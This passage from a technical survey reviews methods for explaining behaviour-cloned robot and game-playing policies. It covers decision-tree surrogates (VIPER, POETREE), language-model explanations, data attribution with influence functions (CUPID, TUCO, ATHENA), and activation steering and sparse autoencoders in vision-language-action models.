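DAgger treats every disagreement as equally serious. Bastani and colleagues' variant, Q-DAgger, weights each state by how much a bad action there could cost:

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

V* is the expected return from state s if the original policy continues from there. If that policy always takes the best action, the weight is the same score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The railway crossing gets a weight of 104 and junction A gets 2. *VIPER*, the version for decision trees, samples its training states in proportion to these weights, so it would draw the crossing 52 times as often as the junction if both were equally common in the data. A small tree then uses its few splits in the states where the choice of action most affects the return.

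VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. Bastani and colleagues used both methods to extract trees from a network that scored a perfect 21 in the Atari game Pong. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to match that score, while DAgger's needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. Even VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for a given performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

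A small tree with a high score may not describe the original policy well, as an example from Bastani and colleagues shows. An agent in a corridor reaches the best prize by walking left and turning down at one spot. A policy that always goes left agrees with the optimal policy everywhere except that spot, but it misses the turn and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another prize that is nearly as large. Q-DAgger's loss is therefore lower for the policy that always goes right. That policy is a sensible choice for an engineer who wants a simple controller to deploy, but a very poor description of the original.

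Bastani and colleagues meant the extracted tree to be deployed, since engineers can prove properties of a decision tree that they can't prove of a large network. They extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong and used a theorem prover to check that it could never lose. The prover found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen. After they added one node to the tree, the prover took less than five seconds to confirm that no such cases remained. The original network did not have this fault, although it might have had others, and they could learn nothing about it from the tree's fault or the later proof.

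A clone has no Q-values from which to compute VIPER's weights. Some agents trained with rewards also lack them, and for these Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with the log of the action's probability, log π*(a | s). This assumes that the agent is optimal with the entropy bonus, as does using entropy to choose clips. If the agent takes its most probable action, a state's weight becomes the log of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest.

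The formula works for any clone that outputs probabilities but, like entropy, it gives the driver's harmless habit the same weight as the railway crossing. It handles the fallen tree better than entropy does. If a clone passes the tree on the left or the right with probability 0.495 each, and drives straight on with probability 0.01, the formula gives that state a weight of 3.9, whereas a summary based on low entropy would leave it out. Even so, the reward that the formula assumes may be just the clone's own log-probabilities.

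Stieger tried other weights that require no separate reward function. He weighted states by the probability of the agent's chosen action, by one minus that probability, or by attribution scores. For agents that output Q-values, he first converted these into probabilities. Across all tasks and tree sizes, the unweighted trees had an average fidelity of 80.2%. Weighting by the action's probability gave 80.3%, which was not a significant difference, and weighting by attribution gave 79.3%, which was significantly worse. Attribution weights did raise the success rate of two-level trees from 1.0% to 2.4%, but this is still too low for a useful controller.

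*EXPLAIN* brings in the reward in another way. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fit a linear surrogate π_I to an expert policy π_E by increasing

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{a} \Big[ \pi_I(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) - \eta\,\big(\pi_I(a \mid s) - \pi_E(a \mid s)\big)^2 \Big]$$

where the sum runs over recorded states. A is the expert's advantage function, and η sets how much imitation counts. Unlike VIPER, the method works from a fixed set of recordings, but these must include the Q-values of all the actions.

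If the expert is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, and the first term only penalises the surrogate's errors, most heavily those that lose the most reward. A clone can be far from optimal, and then the two terms conflict. At junction A, the clone turns east with probability 0.2, and under the town's original reward east has an advantage of 1.6 and north −0.4. If p is the surrogate's probability of turning east, the expression is 1.6p − 0.4(1 − p) − 2η(p − 0.2)². For η = 1 it is greatest at p = 0.7, so the surrogate would usually turn east although the clone usually turns north. For η = 5 it is greatest at p = 0.3, which is closer to the clone's 0.2 but still biased towards the analyst's reward.

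Dispoto and colleagues experimented with experts that had learned from rewards. In a pendulum task with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect, adding the advantage term produced better and more reliable surrogates than imitation alone. In a version of MountainCar, where small errors matter less, imitation was enough. They also applied the method to an agent that traded a financial instrument using data from the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The surrogate's weights amounted to a simple rule of buying when buyers offer more volume at the best price than sellers do, and selling when sellers offer more. The surrogate made a reasonable profit compared with the expert, though only in a simulation without transaction costs.

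The trading rule is a short global explanation that uses no reward, although the method used Q-values to find it. Importance scores for the expert's own inputs had been much less informative, because most inputs scored as important.

### Forty thousand surrogates

Kohler and colleagues' study is the broadest test of what surrogates can achieve. They fitted about 40,000 simpler policies to networks from a public collection of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Of these policies, 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The surrogates were linear formulas, decision trees, *oblique* trees (which test weighted sums of several inputs) and very small neural networks.

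On the classic control tasks, the surrogates nearly always matched the original agents' rewards. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best training method. For the Atari games that method was Q-DAgger, which needs Q-values, or a substitute for them if the original agent is a clone. The Atari agents were also harder to imitate in games with more inputs. Some fairly readable policies could win at Pong, which had 20 inputs, but none could solve Seaquest, which had 180. These results concern reward, so they don't show how often a surrogate chose the same action as the agent it imitated.

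The researchers measured readability without human readers, by rewriting each policy as a plain Python program that performs one operation after another and recording how long it took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. Running time stands for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and size stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. These measures correspond quite well to local and global explanations, respectively. A deep tree is quick to use for one decision because the reader follows a single path, but it may take up more space than a small neural network. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by running time, but some networks were more readable than trees when measured by size.

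No type of surrogate was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best balance of reward and readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. More readable policies did not always earn less reward, and in Pong only the simpler surrogates won, perhaps because they were too simple to fit irrelevant details. However, a policy's size in bytes is a crude measure of how easy it is to understand. A network with 50 weights fits on one page, but few people could predict its output by reading the weights.

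### From a tree to sentences

A person who asks why a robot turned left may not want to read a decision tree, so in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to put part of the tree into words. They fit the tree with DAgger, then give the language model a description of the task and the rules along the tree's path for the current state. They assume that the reward is unknown, so the method could be used on a cloned policy.

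Their main test was a simulated search-and-rescue mission on a grid, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed one of two hand-written strategies. With "Rescue", they dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, and with "Search", they explored all the rooms first. In states where both strategies lead to the same next move and the agent was following Search, GPT-4 named the right strategy 90% of the time when given the tree's path. It was never right when given recorded states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour, because it assumed that an agent on a rescue mission would follow Rescue.

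A language model can therefore fill a gap in the evidence with the goal that makes the most sense. For a clone, that is likely to be the demonstrators' goal. The path corrected the error here, but each condition had only 20 cases. Hand-written strategies are also probably easier to capture in a tree than a neural network is.

The explanations were also local, because a path contains only the rules behind the current action. It may therefore be of little use once the agent has reached its immediate target. In such cases under Rescue, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time from the path-based explanation, and 65% of the time from an explanation produced without any information about the agent's behaviour.

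In a study with 29 participants, most of the results favoured the method. People predicted an agent's next action first without help, then again after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with a path-based explanation as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with an explanation based on recorded actions. The path-based explanations did not differ significantly from those written by a human expert.

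Participants predicted far better with the path-based explanations, yet they did not prefer them to the ones based on recorded actions. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also had to mark false statements and faulty reasoning, and their marks had no significant relation to the actual errors in the explanations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent such errors at the source, since they can't rely on users to notice them. It is therefore important to test explanations by the predictions people make from them rather than by how much people like them.

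### Clones that are readable from the start

We can avoid the problem of fidelity by training a readable policy, such as a decision tree, directly on the demonstrations. The tree is then the clone itself, so there is no separate network for it to misrepresent. This approach is probably the best reply to the claim that a global explanation needs a reward.

*POETREE* does this for doctors' decisions. It uses a *soft* decision tree, which sends each patient to the right at a branching point with probability

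$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where x contains the patient's measurements, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Each leaf holds a probability for every possible action. The tree starts with a single branching point and grows only where another split improves its predictions on held-out data. It can also pass a summary of a patient's history from one visit to the next, which matters when doctors base decisions on earlier results. One of the test policies, for instance, was to treat anyone who had tested positive at any of the last three visits.

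The other tests used real records. In one, the tree predicted whether doctors would order a brain scan for 1,625 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. In another, it predicted antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients from eight measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count. *POETREE* reports that its trees reproduced the decisions more accurately than competing methods, so in these cases readability did not reduce accuracy.

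However, a small fidelity problem can remain. Each branching point depends on a weighted sum of all the inputs, but to make it readable, *POETREE* keeps only the input with the largest weight. Suppose the weights are 4 for a test score and 0.5 for age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the bias b is −2. A patient with a score of 0.45 and an age value of 0.6 goes right with probability 0.52. The simplified rule checks only whether the score is above 0.5, so it sends the same patient left. *POETREE* suggests penalising large weights during training so that the simplification loses less.

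INTERPOLE (Hüyük et al., 2021) instead describes a doctor's choices in terms of beliefs about the patient's condition. It might show, for example, that a doctor orders a scan once the probability of dementia passes a certain level. *POETREE* objects that the method requires a small, known set of possible conditions and does not show how a particular test result changes the decision. But some doctors may find it more natural to discuss a belief than a threshold on a single score.

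A readable clone can still be a long explanation. Without walls, three questions describe the policy of the agent that heads for a goal cell on the 10 by 10 grid. If the goal is to the right, the agent goes right; otherwise, if it is to the left, the agent goes left; otherwise, if it is above, the agent goes up, and if not, down. These rules work for all 100 goal cells and, unlike a reward, need no planner. With walls, the same rules send the agent into them. A tree for one layout may then need almost as many leaves as there are cells, and a new layout may need a new tree. Rules can therefore explain a policy as well as a goal does when the right action depends on a few quantities we can name, but they do much worse when the agent has to plan around obstacles.

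Control tasks with many joints cause a similar problem. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that earned 4,014 points, close to the original network's 4,189. The tree had 9,757 nodes, which would fill about 195 pages at 50 nodes a page.

Images are a greater problem. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong trees the positions of objects rather than the pixels on the screen, as did Kohler and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues' trees can't take images either. Before a tree could explain a robot policy that acts on camera images, someone would have to choose named quantities and extract them from each image. If they omitted something the clone reacts to, such as the dashboard light, the light's effect could appear in the tree as the effect of an obstacle, even if the tree agreed with the clone in 99% of the recorded states.

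## Tracing a policy's behaviour to its demonstrations

A surrogate can show that a clone drives past the school one time in five, but not how it learned to. The cause must lie largely in the demonstrations, since plain cloning uses no other information about the task. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behaviour or performance. It scores recordings, unlike feature attribution, which scores inputs such as a brake light.

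At junction A we can do this by hand. The clone turns north with probability 0.8 because the driver did so on eight of the ten trips. Removing one schoolday trip would lower the probability to 7/9, or 0.78, while removing one Sunday trip would raise it to 8/9, or 0.89. A Sunday trip therefore affects the probability four times as much as a schoolday trip, and if both Sunday trips were removed, the clone would never pass the school. This explains where the clone's habit came from without using a reward.

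A reinforcement learning agent's behaviour is harder to trace to its training data, because the agent collects that data itself. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method that traces such an agent's behaviour to the experiences in one round of training. The method misses indirect effects, in which one round's update leads the agent to collect better data in the next. Behaviour cloning has no such effects, because the demonstrations are fixed in advance.

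However, a neural network has no simple formula like 8/10, so an analyst has to retrain it without some of the data, or estimate what retraining would do.

### Retraining with parts of the data missing

*Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* takes the direct route with a method called R2RISE. The analyst hides random segments of the demonstrations, trains a new policy on the rest, runs it and records its average return. After many repetitions, each segment λ gets the score

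$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi_i)\, m_i(\lambda)$$

N is the number of random masks, π_i is the policy trained with mask i, and R(π_i) is its average return. m_i(λ) is 1 if mask i keeps the segment and 0 if it hides it, and E[M] is the share of the data that the masks keep. If four masks each keep half the data and the resulting policies have average returns of 20, 16, 10 and 6, a segment kept only by the first two masks gets a score of (20 + 16)/(0.5 × 4) = 18, and one kept only by the last two gets 8. The score is roughly the average return of the policies that trained on the segment.

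The 2024 version of the study used the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout and SpaceInvaders. The demonstrator was a program trained by reinforcement learning. For each game, the researchers recorded 20 trajectories of 1,000 steps, cut them into 10-frame snippets, and trained policies with 100 random masks. They tested each policy in 20 trials. Besides plain cloning, they tried adversarial imitation and a method that infers the demonstrator's actions from successive images.

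They first checked whether it matters which frames a policy learns from, by training on ten random selections of equal size. The returns for plain cloning were:

| Game | Demonstrator | Worst of ten selections | Best of ten selections | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 735.0 | 573.2 | 732.1 | 1,884.2 |
| Breakout | 34.7 | 4.2 | 25.8 | 15.6 |
| SpaceInvaders | 679.5 | 330.8 | 529.5 | 486.7 |

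The best Breakout clone scored six times as much as the worst. But the researchers trained only one policy per selection, so some of the spread may come from randomness in training rather than the missing frames.

The BeamRider row is odd because the clone trained on all the data scored more than two and a half times as much as the demonstrator, while none of the ten clones trained on part of the data matched the demonstrator. Neither of the other two imitation methods beat the demonstrator in this game when trained on all the data. The high score may be an error, or the researchers may have scored that clone under different conditions, so it's safer not to rely on it.

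The importance scores identified useful data. When data were scarce, policies trained on the highest-scoring frames performed significantly better than policies trained on the same number of low-scoring ones. In Breakout and SpaceInvaders, this gap closed with more data. The scores also transferred between methods to some extent, as frames that scored highly for plain cloning or adversarial imitation were better than random frames for training the third method. This suggests that the scores partly reflect the game and its demonstrations, not just one particular policy.

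The results were less helpful as explanations. In the maps, important frames were scattered along the trajectories with no visible pattern. The individual frames were easier to interpret, and tended to show the player destroying enemy ships or, in Breakout, the ball rebounding from blocks, walls and the paddle. These events matter for the score, so we would expect a method that weights frames by return to find them whatever the policy had learned. According to the study, it is still unsafe to treat such patterns as global explanations.

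Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The 2023 version of *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* proposed retraining 100 models for each combination of five random seeds and five levels of masking, or 2,500 models in total for one game and one imitation method. This is impractical if a single model takes days to train.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

*Influence functions* estimate an example's effect from a single trained network. Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to explain the predictions of black-box models. The idea is to give one training example z slightly more weight and calculate how fast some quantity f would change as a result:

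$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

θ stands for the trained weights, ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on the example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last factor is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives the resulting movement of the weights, which is small in directions that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. The factor ∇f converts that movement into a change in f. To estimate the effect of removing the example, the analyst reverses the sign and divides by the number of examples.

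The clone at junction A has one parameter, the probability p of turning north, and we can take f to be p. The loss on a schoolday trip is −log p, which has a slope of −1/0.8 = −1.25 at p = 0.8. The loss on a Sunday trip is −log(1 − p), which has a slope of 1/0.2 = 5 at the same point. The second derivative of the average loss there is 0.8/0.8² + 0.2/0.2² = 6.25. The influence of a schoolday trip is 1.25/6.25 = 0.2, and that of a Sunday trip is −5/6.25 = −0.8.

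With ten trips, removing a schoolday trip lowers p by an estimated 0.02, and removing a Sunday trip raises it by an estimated 0.08. The true changes are 0.022 and 0.089. If both Sunday trips are removed, the estimates add up to 0.16, but the true change is 0.20. By the estimate, the clone would still have a 4% chance of passing the school, but it would actually have none. Adding up separate influences becomes less reliable as the analyst removes more of the data.

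For a large network, H is far too big to invert directly. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where H is positive definite, which nobody can guarantee for a network that large. Practical methods therefore use approximations of H. Researchers can test these methods by retraining the policy on the data they select.

### From actions to outcomes

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied influence functions to cloned robot policies. They define the *action influence* of a demonstrated step as its effect on the log-probability of an action that the clone took in a test run. This shows which data led to the action, but not whether the action was any good. The *performance influence* of a demonstration ξ is its effect on the clone's expected return, which they show to be

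$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where τ is a run of the clone, T its number of steps, R(τ) its return and Ψ_a the action influence. In their experiments, R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration therefore scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. The proof uses the same step as the policy-gradient formula for reinforcement learning.

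In the town, where each trip involves one decision, a schoolday demonstration raises the log-probability of north at a rate of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and lowers that of east at a rate of 0.2/0.2 = 1. The clone takes the detour on 80% of trips, for a return of 5, and the main road on the other 20%, for a return of 7. The performance influence of a schoolday trip is therefore 0.8 × 5 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 7 × 1 = −0.4. The same calculation gives 1.6 for a Sunday trip.

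Agia and colleagues' bookshelf experiment shows how useful it can be to trace a policy's behaviour to its demonstrations. A robot had to pull out a book horizontally or, if another book lay on top of it, vertically. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. In tests with a white background, which had appeared more often with the horizontal motion, the cloned policy succeeded only 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall.

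The researchers scored the demonstrations using 25 test runs and found that the harmful ones showed horizontal pulls against a white background. A new clone trained on the filtered data succeeded 84% of the time. The fault resembles the brake-light problem, but they found and fixed it through the data, without needing to analyse the clone's inputs. A rival method, trained to tell failed runs from successful ones, seemed to attribute the failures to the book on top.

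In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up first. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding, and the clone always slid the bin. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the clone failed every time. New clones trained on data chosen using the scores succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

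Every test run of the original clone failed, so all the returns were −1. In an exact calculation, equal returns would give every demonstration a score of zero. In the town example, a score of 1 for arriving by either route gives 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. An estimate from 25 runs doesn't cancel exactly. The remainder ranks the demonstrations by action influence with the sign reversed, since the returns indicate only that whatever the robot was doing was wrong.

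Agia and colleagues also tested the method on simulated tasks whose demonstrations came from people of varying skill. In one task, removing almost any demonstration made the clone worse, while in another about 15% of the data was enough. The demonstrations people rated best did not always produce the best policies. Between 25 and 100 test runs were enough for a stable ranking, and calculating the scores took about as much computation as training the policy.

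*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents this approach as a framework for policy interpretability. But the approach produces a ranked list of demonstrations, and *CUPID* leaves to future work the question of what the influential ones have in common. In the bookshelf task, the researchers could interpret the ranking because they had built the two motions and the background colours into the data. Someone with a training set as large as OpenVLA's would first have to work out which properties to look for.

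### Held-out loss, success and return

Later work differs mainly in what it measures the demonstrations' influence on. *DataMIL* (2025) uses *datamodels*, which predict a model's performance from the examples in its training set. According to *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026), DataMIL scores data by the cloned policy's loss on held-out demonstrations, so scoring requires no test runs. Estimating the scores takes several times as much computation as training a policy on all the data.

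Lee and colleagues also use held-out demonstrations, but compare each training step only with the most relevant held-out step:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')} \; g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

Here g is the gradient of the action's log-probability, scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means that training on the step would move the weights in exactly the direction that makes the held-out action more likely. They take the maximum over held-out steps because most are irrelevant to any given training step. Picking up an object, for example, has little to do with turning a screw. They then average the scores within each demonstration and keep the demonstrations with the highest averages.

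In simulation, the training data contained 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a drinks can in a bin, and the held-out set contained ten successes. Of the steps the method kept, 99.4% came from successful attempts. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

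*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to scoring demonstrations by outcomes but keeps a separate score for each test run. Suppose one demonstration has influences of 3 and 1 on two successful runs, and another has influences of 1 and 3. CUPID would add these up and give both demonstrations the same score. TUCO splits the first into a shared part of (2, 2) and a remainder of (1, −1), and the second into (2, 2) and (−1, 1). It uses the shared part to measure usefulness and the remainders to avoid choosing several demonstrations that do the same thing.

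Zhu and colleagues tested several methods on three real-robot tasks. Each method chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to add to ten real ones, and the researchers ran each resulting policy 40 times per task.

| Simulated data | Chosen by | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | no selection | 17.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| 600 at random | chance | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
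| DataMIL | held-out loss | 22.5 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 62.5 |
| CUPID | return | 75.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| TUCO | return and variety | 82.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

The methods based on return did best on average, although DataMIL beat CUPID on one task and tied with it on another. TUCO was significantly better than random selection on Peg and CupCake, but Zhu and colleagues did not report significance tests against CUPID or DataMIL.

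*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scaled up return-weighted influence to the vision-language-action model π0. For 2,500 simulated demonstrations of 50 tasks, its approximations reduced the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. A model fine-tuned on half of these demonstrations succeeded about as often as one fine-tuned on all of them (43.36% against 43.42%), and slightly more often in randomised scenes (17.30% against 15.44%).

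On six real-robot tasks, the model trained on two-thirds of the data succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 60% for the model trained on everything. That difference, 12 successes in 150 trials, could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also found that data chosen with π0 improved its successor, π0.5, whose average success rate in simulation rose from 41.3% to 52.5% when a tenth of the demonstrations were removed. As with R2RISE, the scores seem to partly measure properties of the demonstrations rather than of the policy being examined.

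### Explaining performance without explaining aims

R2RISE, CUPID, TUCO and ATHENA all weight demonstrations by a return, a measure of success that the analyst has to supply. The return played no part in the clone's training, and the explanation depends on which one the analyst chooses. Under the town's original reward, a schoolday trip has an influence of −0.4 and a Sunday trip has 1.6, so an engineer who wanted to improve the clone would remove schoolday trips. If the engineer instead tests the clone only on schooldays and subtracts 4 for passing the school, the main road is worth 3. A schoolday trip then has an influence of 0.4 and a Sunday trip has −1.6, so the engineer would remove Sunday trips.

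The clone, its demonstrations and the action influences are the same in both cases, but the scores change sign when the engineer chooses a different test. The scores therefore explain how well the clone does by a given standard and which demonstrations are responsible, rather than what the clone aims at.

An engineer may reasonably think that tracing behaviour to particular demonstrations is the explanation that matters. Someone whose robot keeps dropping books already knows what counts as success and wants to know which recordings to remove. The engineer can also test the scores by removing those recordings and training the policy again. Input attributions and extracted rules can rarely be tested so directly.

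However, the test is run on a new clone. It shows that the data made a difference, but not what the old clone will do in a state nobody has tried. The robot in the bookshelf task might also have reacted to the colour of the table, and a list of harmful recordings would not reveal this unless somebody thought to compare the tables in them.

Using held-out loss removes the need for a return, but someone may still have to judge which runs succeeded. Lee and colleagues chose successful demonstrations for their held-out set. They point out that if every run in CUPID's test set is a success with a return of 1, its score is the sum of a step's influences on all the held-out steps. Whoever chose the successful runs has then supplied the measure of success. When they instead used 20 of the clone's own runs, they had to label 5 as successes and 15 as failures, and they subtracted the scores based on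 the failures.

An analyst could hold out demonstrations whether or not they succeeded, and explain only how well the clone copies them. But a clone can copy demonstrations well and still perform badly. The clone that braked only in response to its own dashboard light matched 99% of the recorded steps, so demonstrations that taught it to rely on the light would look helpful on this measure.

Some methods save computation by rating demonstrations without a trained policy, for example by how smoothly the robot moves, but recent audits found them unreliable. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) tested seven metrics and found that those based only on actions failed to detect structural errors in the demonstrations. Choosing data with these metrics did not improve the policy. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) trained clones on the half of the data that each of several metrics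 rated higher, with ten random seeds per condition. None of the metrics recovered the useful signal that the study showed was in the data.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) is more encouraging, since two of the metrics it tested performed nearly as well as a perfect selection of demonstrations. It also warns that a metric can appear to detect bad demonstrations when it is detecting their length. It mainly recommends judging a metric by the policy trained on the demonstrations it selects, which again requires a measure of success.

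Action influence seems more promising than performance influence for explaining what a clone does. An analyst could group the clone's runs by behaviour, such as passing the school or taking the detour, and list the demonstrations that did most to make each behaviour likely. This would need no return, and it would suit readers who predict by similarity, as most participants did in Lage and colleagues' HIV task. Researchers could test it in the same way, by showing people the most influential demonstrations and asking them to predict the clone's actions in new states. CUPID already computes the necessary numbers before it combines them into a single performance score.

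## Experiments that change activations inside robot policies

An analyst can trace a clone's behaviour to its demonstrations without knowing how the network works. Other researchers study the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes from the camera images, the instruction and the robot's position. They record these numbers while the robot works, change some of them and observe how the robot's behaviour changes. This requires no reward function or retraining.

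Most of these experiments use vision-language-action models built from *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to this list, called the *residual stream*. Some robot models have two stacks, one for images and text and a smaller one, the *action expert*, that generates movements. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers and outputs 50 movements at a time.

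### How the policies learned to act

The policies in the main experiments learned from demonstrations, without a reward. They output actions in different forms, so their training losses also differ.

| Policy | Parameters | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | predict each demonstrated action as seven tokens, each standing for one of 256 ranges of values |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | output the demonstrated movements as numbers, with the absolute error as the loss |
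| π0-FAST | 3 billion | predict the demonstrated movements as compressed action tokens |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | turn random noise into the demonstrated movements (flow matching) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | the same |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | the same |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | the same |

In *flow matching*, each training step mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε, and the network learns to predict the difference a − ε. If the movement is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the network should predict 0.8. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and moves towards an action in a few steps (ten for π0.5). The training target is still based on the demonstrator's movement, so this is behaviour cloning with a different loss.

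Most of the experiments used versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tabletop tasks, such as putting alphabet soup in a basket.

### Why features are hard to name

The simplest way to read activations is with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict something the researcher already knows, such as the gripper's position. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that probes on late layers could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model that took instructions. Yet on one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction and 100% of the time with the correct one.

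Probes also find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites the activations h as a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the k largest numbers, where k is often 64, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. Each entry of z is called a *feature*, and researchers hope each one stands for something recognisable, such as "the gripper is closing".

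Researchers can guess what a feature in a language model stands for by reading the passages where it is active or checking which words it makes more likely. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* why this is harder for robots. A feature that pushes the next command three millimetres to the left could be part of reaching for a cup, avoiding a bottle or correcting a wobble. The command's purpose becomes clear only after many more steps. To check a guess, researchers have to run the robot or a simulator repeatedly, which takes much longer than reading text.

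Jin and colleagues therefore start from events in the robot's behaviour. An algorithm picks out turning points in the gripper's path, groups similar ones within each task, and looks for features whose activity jumps or briefly spikes at those moments. A vision-language model can then label a group "grasp" or "release". But the label describes the event, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

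### Steering with words from the language model

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a way to use words after all. In each layer of a transformer, part of the computation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here x is the input to that part of the layer, f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, and w_i is the vector that the neuron contributes. Because w_i has the same form as the network's final output, researchers can calculate which vocabulary tokens it makes more likely. If these include several words for slowness, they label the neuron "slow". Häon and colleagues examined ten such vectors from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it was built on. The share of vectors with a recognisable pattern was similar in both models, so training on robot actions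 had not erased the vocabulary.

They tested whether these labels relate to movement by fixing the activations of groups of neurons at a chosen value while the policy ran, a technique known as *steering*. In simulation with OpenVLA, activating "fast" neurons produced gripper movements 28% larger on average than activating "slow" ones.

They then fine-tuned π0-FAST on recordings from their own robot arm. In the demonstrations, the arm lifted a toy penguin to various heights in one task and moved a toy seal at various speeds in another, but the instructions did not mention height or speed. Activating "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements. But activating "high" or "fast" neurons gave roughly the same results as no steering, perhaps because the policy already moved high and fast by default. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the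 unsteered commands, and the researchers compared these with the commands the steered versions would have given, so the test does not show how a complete steered run would have gone.

The labels can also mislead. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron associated with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another. Labelled neurons are therefore only possible controls, and each still needs testing on the robot and task in question.

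### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of the activations' variance it reproduces, but this can be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose the activations encode only two things: the height of the arm, with a variance of 99, and which of two cups the arm is reaching for, with a variance of 1. An autoencoder that reproduces only the height explains 99% of the variance, but a policy running on its output has no information about which cup to pick up.

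Jin and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the policy control the simulated robot.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained (%) | Normal success (%) | Success with reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 0.2 |
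| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5 | 68.0 | 34.8 |
| π0.5 images and text, layer 11 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9 | 96.4 | 97.2 |

The robot never completed a task with the autoencoder for layer 16 of OpenVLA, although that autoencoder explained almost all the variance. The π0.5 autoencoders explained less variance, but the success rate stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

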